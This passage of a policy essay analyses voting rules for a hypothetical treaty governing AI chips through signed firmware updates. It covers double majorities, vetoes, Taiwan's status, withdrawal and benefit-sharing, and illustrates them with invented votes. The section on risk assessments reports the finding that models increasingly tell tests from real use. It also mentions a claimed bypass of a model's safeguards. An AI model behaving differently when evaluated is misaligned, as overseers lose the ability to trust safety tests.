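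They would also have to decide how a state changes class. If class depended on current capacity, one party's export licensing could influence another party's class. After the US Commerce Department loosened its licensing rule in January 2026, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new policy could let up to a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 into China. Chinese companies owned 5 percent of the world total, or about a million H100 equivalents if Google's 5 million were a quarter of that total. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so American officials could roughly double China's stock by granting licences, or hold it down by refusing them.

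The tiers in Washington's abandoned licensing rule of January 2025 are the closest thing to an official division so far, but they have the same weakness because American officials drew them up. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places India, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Singapore and Malaysia outside the top tier, although Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. A treaty could avoid this by naming the members of each class in an annex and reviewing the list every few years. Governments would then argue about the list directly, which is at least more open than arguing about how many H100s a Huawei chip is equivalent to.

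### Taiwan's place in a treaty

Taiwan would pose a problem wherever the threshold between chip-rich and chip-poor states was set. The Montreal Protocol is open to states and to regional organisations such as the EU. Taiwan is not a party to it, nor a member of the United Nations, which has recognised Beijing's government as the only representative of China since 1971. If a chip treaty used the same membership clause and depositary, Taiwan would have no vote and no obligations, even though it makes most of the fastest AI chips. China might offer to accept the treaty on Taiwan's behalf, but Taiwan's government would reject that, and so might the United States.

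Other organisations let Taiwan take part without requiring it to be a state. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it takes part as a "fishing entity" in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific. China is a member of both. The fishing commission is a useful precedent because its members can decide contested matters by a vote that needs three-quarters of each of two groups, and Taiwan votes in one of them.

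A chip treaty could similarly admit "chip-producing entities". Beijing would have to accept wording that gave Taiwan a vote on an issue of far greater military importance than tuna fishing. If it refused, the other parties could ask TSMC to follow the rules under contracts or American export law. Taiwan would then be bound in practice by rules it had no say in.

### An invented vote with 68 parties

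The following vote is invented. Suppose a chip treaty has 68 parties with one vote each. Eight are chip-rich, including the United States and China, and 60 are chip-poor. The parties vote on lowering the size at which states must report a training run, and they use the ozone treaty's present rule. If everyone votes, the proposal needs:

- 46 votes overall, since two-thirds of 68 is 45.3;
- 5 votes from the eight chip-rich parties;
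- 31 votes from the 60 chip-poor parties.

Bare majorities in the two classes add up to only 36 votes, short of the 46 needed overall. The proposal therefore needs 38 chip-poor votes if all eight chip-rich parties favour it, and 41 if only five do. As in the ozone treaty today, requiring a separate majority in each class protects the smaller class more than the larger one.

The smallest group that can block the proposal is four chip-rich parties, or 6 percent of the membership, because a 4–4 tie among the chip-rich is not a majority. Chip-poor parties acting alone need 23 votes to block it by keeping the total in favor below 46.

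If the United States votes no and everyone else votes yes, the proposal passes by 67 to 1, with seven of the eight chip-rich votes. If China also votes no, it passes by 66 to 2, with six of the eight. The two countries could block the change only if two more chip-rich parties joined them.

If all N members of the chip-rich class vote, half of them, rounded up, can block a proposal.

| Chip-rich members | Majority needed | Members needed to block |
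|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 24 | 13 | 12 |

If only states with the whole production chain counted as chip-rich, the United States and China would each have a veto. In a class of four, the two could block a proposal together, and in a class of 24 they would need ten allies. Both might therefore argue for a narrow definition. States such as the Netherlands would have reason to want a somewhat wider one. But too wide a class would not protect the states with the most chips, because states with a single small data centre could outvote them.

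### The same vote weighted by computing power

If the chip treaty replaced its class majorities with a version of the 1987 ozone rule, a two-thirds majority would also have to hold at least half of the world's AI computing power. In this example, the United States has 72 percent of that power and China has 10 percent, which are round figures close to Epoch AI's estimates. The other six chip-rich parties have 2 percent each, and the 60 chip-poor parties have 0.1 percent each.

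| Who votes no | Present ozone rule | 1987 rule with computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Passes, 67–1 | Fails, with 28% of computing power in favour |
| China | Passes, 67–1 | Passes, with 90% in favour |
| United States and China | Passes, 66–2 | Fails, with 18% in favour |
| Four other chip-rich parties | Fails, with a 4–4 tie in their class | Passes, with 92% in favour |
| 23 chip-poor parties | Fails, 45–23 | Fails, 45–23 |

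The weighted rule would give the United States a veto but give China nothing comparable. It would also let the United States and any 45 of the chip-poor parties pass a change that China and the other six chip-rich parties opposed. China would be very unlikely to accept that. Weighting votes only within the chip-rich class, roughly as the tropical timber agreement does with its importers, would not help, because the United States would have 72 of that class's 94 points.

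The choice of measure matters here too. If votes were weighted by the number of data centre groups each party has in the Oxford census, the United States would have 20 percent and China 17 percent. A proposal could then pass with 64 percent in favour even if both opposed it. In 1987 the parties were dividing influence over chemicals that many industrial countries used in large amounts. One country has most of the AI chip total on some measures, so weighting votes by one of those measures would come close to letting it decide alone.

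### Why major states would want to be approvers

Aarne and Petrie's design requires every approver to sign each update, but they also considered voting. In their general version, an update passes if it gets k of n votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and even large companies might have enough bargaining power to get some. Google, for example, owns about five times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together.

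They expect major states to refuse any arrangement in which others could outvote them, because it is difficult to guarantee that a rule is neutral. A majority could adopt a ruleset that slowed down one type of chip or model, knowing that a single state was the main user of that type. Its motive might be a political quarrel or a wish to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. In the invented vote, 66 parties could do this to the United States and China at once. A state that foresees this will demand enough votes to block new rules by itself, which in effect makes it an approver.

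Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes a state needs for a veto at n − k, but the exact figure is one higher, because n − k opponents leave exactly the k votes required to pass a decision. In the example, where 46 of 68 votes are required, a state would need 23 to block a decision. If the United States received extra votes while the other 67 parties kept one each, it would need 34 of the new total of 101. For the United States and China each to have a veto, both would need 67 votes if the other 66 parties kept one each. Formal approver status would provide the same power more simply.

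Past treaties fit this prediction, since Bélanger and Morin found vetoes most often where power was most unequal among members. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that vetoes have a drawback. If every approver must agree that a risk justifies a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks sets the level of caution for everyone. Suppose three approvers would ban training runs above 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, respectively. The strictest ban all three would sign is at 10²⁷. Adding approvers can loosen the limit but not tighten it, and it slows agreement.

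Aarne and Petrie give one reason why a state might accept a rule that lets others outvote it. A supermajority that can overrule any single member can also stop one member from becoming too powerful. A state might agree to this if it was sufficiently unsure whether it would be the member the others wanted to restrain.

Suppose each new rule benefits every state but one by 10 and harms that one by 30, and that no rule passes while states have vetoes. With eight states, each equally likely to be the loser, a state's expected gain from giving up its veto is 7/8 × 10 − 1/8 × 30, or 5 per rule, so it should give up the veto. A state that expects to be the loser half the time would lose 10 per rule on average and should keep its veto. With these numbers, a state should give up its veto only if its chance of being the loser is below one in four.

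This reasoning is more likely to persuade the Netherlands or India than the United States, whose companies lead in AI and own most of the chips. American officials would have little doubt that other countries would want to restrain the United States. China's position is less clear. It could reasonably fear being outvoted by American allies, but it might also welcome a rule that stopped the United States from blocking restrictions on the leading American developers. Each country might give up its own veto to remove the other's, but it would have to believe that the remaining chip-rich states would not side with its rival.

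Aarne and Petrie think major states would not accept being shut out of leading AI research indefinitely, even with a baseline ruleset to fall back on.

### Smaller states as one approver

If only a few powerful states could approve updates, other states would have little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could have a stake by acting as one collective approver. In the invented treaty, the 60 chip-poor parties would share one signature, and no update could pass without it.

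The double majority has a similar effect on the chip-poor side. If the 60 states decided by majority whether to sign, an update would need 31 of them, the same number as under the double majority. Aarne and Petrie do not specify how the group would decide. If it needed unanimity, a single small state could block every update, and a powerful state could try to buy its refusal.

The chip-poor parties could more easily block an update under the ozone rule. The overall two-thirds requirement would allow 23 of them to block it, whereas blocking a collective signature decided by majority would take 30. They would also gain more from a successful vote, since it would bind the United States even if the United States had opposed it.

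The two arrangements differ on the chip-rich side. Under the ozone rule, the chip-rich parties form another collective, in which five can commit the other three. In Aarne and Petrie's arrangement, each major power signs for itself. With the United States and China as individual approvers, either could block the invented proposal, even with 67 votes in favour. A double majority therefore works like two collective approvers plus an overall vote, and gives no major state an individual veto.

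Engineers could build the collective signature into the chips. In a threshold signature scheme, each of the 60 governments would hold one share of a signing key, and any 31 shares would produce a valid signature. This would still not fully match the ozone rule, which counts only parties that vote yes or no. If 40 chip-poor parties voted, 21 would be a majority of their class, but 21 shares would not be enough to sign the update.

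Giving a state its own key poses a more serious difficulty. If the United States holds a key that every update requires, it can lose the vote 67 to 1 and still block the change by refusing to sign. A double majority could decide the outcome only if the chips accepted updates without requiring any particular state's signature, and the United States and China would have to agree to that before the first chip left the factory.

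## Whether a double majority would be legitimate for AI chip rules

Suppose the United States and China agreed to chips that accept updates without either country's signature. A majority of chip-rich states and a majority of chip-poor states could then together change the rules on those chips over the objections of either country, or of dozens of smaller ones. Advance consent, the freedom to leave and sound expert evidence help to justify an ozone adjustment. They would matter for chip rules too, but most of them would be harder to secure.

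### Knowing and free consent

Governments negotiating a chip treaty could study seven adjustments to the Montreal Protocol before accepting a similar procedure. If the treaty also set a minimum and maximum for each number that a vote could change, no party could later claim that it had not known how much a majority could change.

States joining an AI chip treaty would know less about the costs. As computing gets cheaper, a training limit of 10²⁶ operations might restrict a handful of companies when a state ratifies the treaty and hundreds ten years later. A treaty that lapsed after eight years unless its parties renewed it would let each government consent again with better information.

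The US government currently opposes international authority over AI, so if it ratified a chip treaty anyway, nobody could plausibly call its consent careless or forced. Chip-poor states would have less choice. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with states that regulate it, and deny advanced chips and cloud computing to states that stay outside the agreement. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub of their own, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Under the *Chips for Peace* proposal, such a country could not buy or rent advanced chips if it refused to join.

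The ozone treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it, but the goods it withholds are the ones that damage the ozone layer. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, the material he compares them to. Denying a country all advanced chips would deprive its hospitals and weather forecasters as well as any dangerous project. The restriction would be easier to defend if it applied only to clusters large enough to train leading models.

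A rival supplier would also make it easier for countries to refuse. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. But Huawei currently makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's.

### Leaving when the chips still need signatures

A state's factories keep working after it leaves the ozone treaty. But suppose a country has spent about $310 million on 10,000 governed chips and then leaves a chip treaty. Its withdrawal would be legally valid but have almost no practical effect. It could keep installing the other parties' updates, which would subject it to new rules on which it had no vote, or it could stop, and its chips would lock when their firmware expired.

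Aarne and Petrie count this as an advantage, because no state could abandon the rules overnight. A state able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing ungoverned ones, but the others would have time to react. They add that no state now has the whole supply chain for leading chips, and that the parties could choose to keep it that way. If they did, even the strongest members could not realistically leave, and no member could justify a disputed rule by saying that outvoted states were free to do so.

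Letting a departing state unlock its chips would be worse, because it could collect chips as a member and leave once it had enough. A fairer arrangement would let it keep the ruleset that applied before the vote it objected to, so that it would not gain from leaving or have to obey the new rule. Someone would have to keep signing security fixes for that older version, and the remaining parties would have to tolerate a country running its chips under looser limits than their own.

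Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would not have to install updates, so they would accept only those that gave them more freedom. A buyer would know the strictest rule a chip could ever enforce, which would make consent at purchase much more meaningful. But the parties could not tighten the rules when new dangers appeared, or force owners to repair a security flaw. A ratchet would make sense mainly if states began with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious accident, and then voted on what to allow.

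A state outvoted under the Montreal Protocol must still act to comply, by issuing regulations and inspecting factories, and its legislature or courts can slow it down. Chips that enforce rules automatically would block forbidden computation without any action by the state. This would be fairer in one way, because a powerful state could not ignore a rule that weaker states obey. But it would also remove the last protection against a majority that exceeds its powers, because a government could not delay compliance while it argues its case. A chip treaty would therefore need to settle such disputes before a rule takes effect on the chips, for example by suspending a contested update for 60 days while independent judges decide whether it counts as an adjustment.

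### Whether an agreed assessment of AI risk exists

Parties to the Montreal Protocol must base adjustments on expert assessments. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), whose second edition came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed. China, India, Kenya and over two dozen other countries or organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the United States declined to back the report.

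The report makes no policy recommendations, whereas the ozone treaty's technical panel recommended a faster HCFC phase-out in 2007. It also describes its evidence as uneven. The evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities is solid. In one competition, for example, an AI agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers rely more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

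Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is in the second group. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant ones. That conclusion rests on research published before December 2025, so it does not cover models released since. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

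The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The UN panel's leaders declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise its evidence.

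Annual reports may also be too slow. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between threefold and eightfold in a year. The panel acknowledges that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

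These assessments would give a majority much stronger support for some rules than for others. Lowering the size at which states must report a training run is easy to defend when experts are uncertain, because the reports would reduce the uncertainty. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations needs evidence that runs of that size are dangerous, and neither assessment proposes such a threshold. If a rule lets a model run only after it passes safety tests, a pass may prove little, because Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

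### What could replace substitutes and the Multilateral Fund

A country that gives up training large models cannot switch to a substitute the way CFC users did, but it could use models trained elsewhere. *Chips for Peace* is the best-known proposal to give countries access to such models in return for restraint.

O'Keefe suggests letting recipient states choose among subsidised access to leading models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants those states to help design the scheme from the start, partly because similar promises about nuclear technology disappointed many developing countries. He also warns that a recipient might take shared chips or models and then break the agreement.

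Later discussion has raised doubts about the donors too. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, which supports the plan, asks what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology with countries that might contribute nothing or use it against American allies. It answers that China would otherwise make the offer first. It proposes inviting states that could one day make their own chips, even if they are not like-minded, because excluding them might produce a rival bloc. This argument gives rich countries little reason to invite the poorest ones, which have no prospect of making chips.

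Camelli and de Mooij propose a UN framework with regional computing hubs, shared access to chips, datasets in more languages, and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. Demand for this is strong among governments, the only group to rank building capacity first in the consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI. Most other groups put safety first. But the dialogue cannot negotiate treaties, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. A voluntary fund would also be weaker than the Montreal Protocol's fund, which sets each developed party's share.

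Existing offers are modest or come with limits. Pax Silica, an American partnership on chip and mineral supply chains, plans three grants of at most $50 million each for tracking shipments. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought China's new organisation offered no clear commitments, although China has helped other countries by releasing open models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended data centre partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in AI. The Gulf states would get chips and accept a ceiling, with no ceiling on the United States.

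Even a small compulsory levy can matter. In the invented treaty with 68 parties, the eight chip-rich states have 94 percent of the world's AI computing power and the other 60 have 6 percent. If the chip-rich states gave the other 60 the use of 1 percent of their capacity, those 60 would have about 16 percent more computing power.

Recipients would also want to know that nobody could take the benefits away. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to run a shared model on the recipient's own governed chips. The recipient could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the donor could not withdraw it. This would largely address O'Keefe's worry about stolen assets, but it conflicts with his plan to cut off states that break the rules. One compromise would be to let states keep the models they have received but give new ones only to states in good standing.

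### What a state could lose

Refrigerants were valuable, but no government expected to dominate the world by making them. O'Keefe argues that the first countries to develop advanced AI may take an outsized share of its benefits and make it harder for others to catch up. Bengio and colleagues report one estimate that AI could raise growth in rich economies more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Aarne and Petrie write that a lead in AI could help a state advance even faster and eventually weaken its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

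In a simple model of two rival powers, keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an uncontrolled race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race would end in catastrophe with probability p, and the first state to break the agreement would otherwise win with probability q, then breaking it is worth W × (1 − p) × q. A state should keep the agreement as long as breaking it is worth less than 1.

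Suppose the value of victory, W, is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, p, is 10 percent. A state should then break the agreement only if moving first would give it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If W is 2, that threshold falls to 56 percent. If p then rises to one in three, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Whether a government would stay in the agreement therefore depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe, which experts disagree about.

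The model assumes that the agreement preserves the balance of power. A state that expected to lose important votes might value membership at only 0.8. With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, a 60 percent chance of winning the race would be enough to make it leave. High stakes therefore give an outvoted state a stronger complaint and a stronger motive to cheat. They also strengthen the majority's case, because a state that ignored a well-founded limit could endanger everyone, including people whose governments had no part in the race.

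### Outvoting a major power on security

Many officials would say this discussion is academic because major powers will never let others outvote them on security, and the record supports them. The White House opposes giving international bodies authority over AI standards that Russia and China could influence, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that an American official at the UN rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported a global framework.

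China's support has limits too. Only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a declaration at a summit on military AI in February 2026, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, although it was not binding. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute, the UN General Assembly had agreed only to hold informal exchanges on military AI and security in 2026.

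The most useful reply is to keep the scope narrow, with a floor and a ceiling on each number to limit how far a vote could go against a government. The treaty could also exempt particular weapons but keep the training limit for all large clusters, which would be fairer than exempting all military systems. The first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, has exemptions for national security and the private sector, and GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) expects them to weaken it. A military exemption would do more damage in a chip treaty, because a military data centre can train the same models as a civilian one. The states with the largest armed forces could then escape limits that bound everyone else.

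A fallback ruleset would help less, because it would still shut a major power out of leading research. The duty to seek consensus first is also only partly reassuring. The ozone parties have apparently never needed to vote on an adjustment, but a defence ministry would still plan for a vote on chip rules.

These replies probably would not persuade the US government today. That is a reason to doubt that such a treaty will exist, but it doesn't affect whether the treaty would be legitimate. If the major powers did accept the procedure, knowing how much they might lose, their earlier reluctance would not weaken their consent.

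### Concessions and bought votes

A second objection is that chip-poor states could use their numbers to demand chips, money or models. In the invented treaty, they could not vote themselves these things alone, because every change also needs the support of five of the eight chip-rich parties. But 23 chip-poor parties can block a change, so they could demand these things in return for their votes.

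Some of this would be ordinary bargaining. Developing countries accepted earlier HCFC limits in 2007 in return for a promise of funding, and few people would call that extortion. A country that wants compensation for the cost of a new rule is asking the others to pay for something they want, but one that holds up an urgent safety limit until it gets a trade deal is exploiting their danger. Aarne and Petrie observe that some people might even welcome the power to hold up the whole system, since it could force the strongest states to share benefits or take more care.

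Vote buying is more troubling. Each chip-poor party in the example has 0.1 percent of the world's computing power. The United States could increase the holdings of 23 of them by a tenth with about a third of 1 percent of its own, and so secure enough votes to block any rule it disliked. China could do the same. Chip-poor governments would then receive concessions while the great powers controlled the outcome.

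Several rules would limit both problems. The parties could negotiate benefits every three years, as the ozone parties do with their fund, so that states could not demand separate benefits for each safety vote. They could also require each government to disclose any chips or money it receives from another party. Urgent limits could take effect temporarily before the vote. If existing firmware renewed itself by default, a blocking group could preserve the current rules but could not threaten to shut down the chips.

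### Control by one producer or by two powers

Without a treaty, producer states decide alone. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the AI company Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order covered every foreign country and every foreign person in the United States. An official said the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) indicates that the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 within six weeks. A government that alone held the signing key for chips could restrict them in the same way.

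Speed is the best argument for leaving control with one government, since a serious security flaw might do its damage in days. An elected government also answers to its own voters, and a country is normally free to decide what it sells.

Foreign users, however, had no vote and no forum to object in. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that Washington had shown a willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove its best models from foreign use (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Many members of Pax Silica have since sought reassurance that they will keep their access. Lutnick has offered "trusted partners" privileged access, and CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* points out that this would make access a favour from Washington. One country can also control only its own technology. American export law does not cover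 Chinese models, which CEPA expected to match Fable 5 within months.

The other likely arrangement is agreement between a few powers, as in MIRI's plan to give the United States and China each a veto. Each would be bound only by rules it had accepted, so neither could complain that the other had imposed them. The remaining states would not have consented to any of the rules. The table compares the arrangements, using the 68 invented parties.

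| Who wants the change | US control | US and China must agree | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US, to loosen a limit | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Only the US and China, to loosen a limit | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the US, to tighten a limit | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| All chip-rich and 20 chip-poor states, to tighten a limit | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last row is less damaging to the case for a double majority than it looks. Forty states with few chips block a limit that every major power wants, but the chip-rich states could still adopt the stricter limit at home, as the ozone treaty allows, and it would then cover at least 94 percent of the world's computing power. The second row matters more, because if two powers loosen a limit for themselves and an accident follows, people in the other 66 countries may suffer too. Of these arrangements, only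 a double majority would give those countries' governments a say.

For those 66 countries, a double majority is arguably the most legitimate way to make rules. For the United States and China, a mutual veto is safer, so they could reasonably ask why they should accept more risk to give other countries a vote. The justification would have to be that their decisions already impose risks on those countries.

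An outvoted state's position would be easier to accept if the chips only reported how they were used. The parties could set limits by double majority, and each government could use the chips to prove that it was complying. An outvoted state could then openly refuse to comply and face the consequences, as it can under the ozone treaty. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce, because the other states could respond as soon as they detected a breach. The agreement would fail if a few hours of forbidden computing were enough to cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage, but they considered this implausible in 2025.
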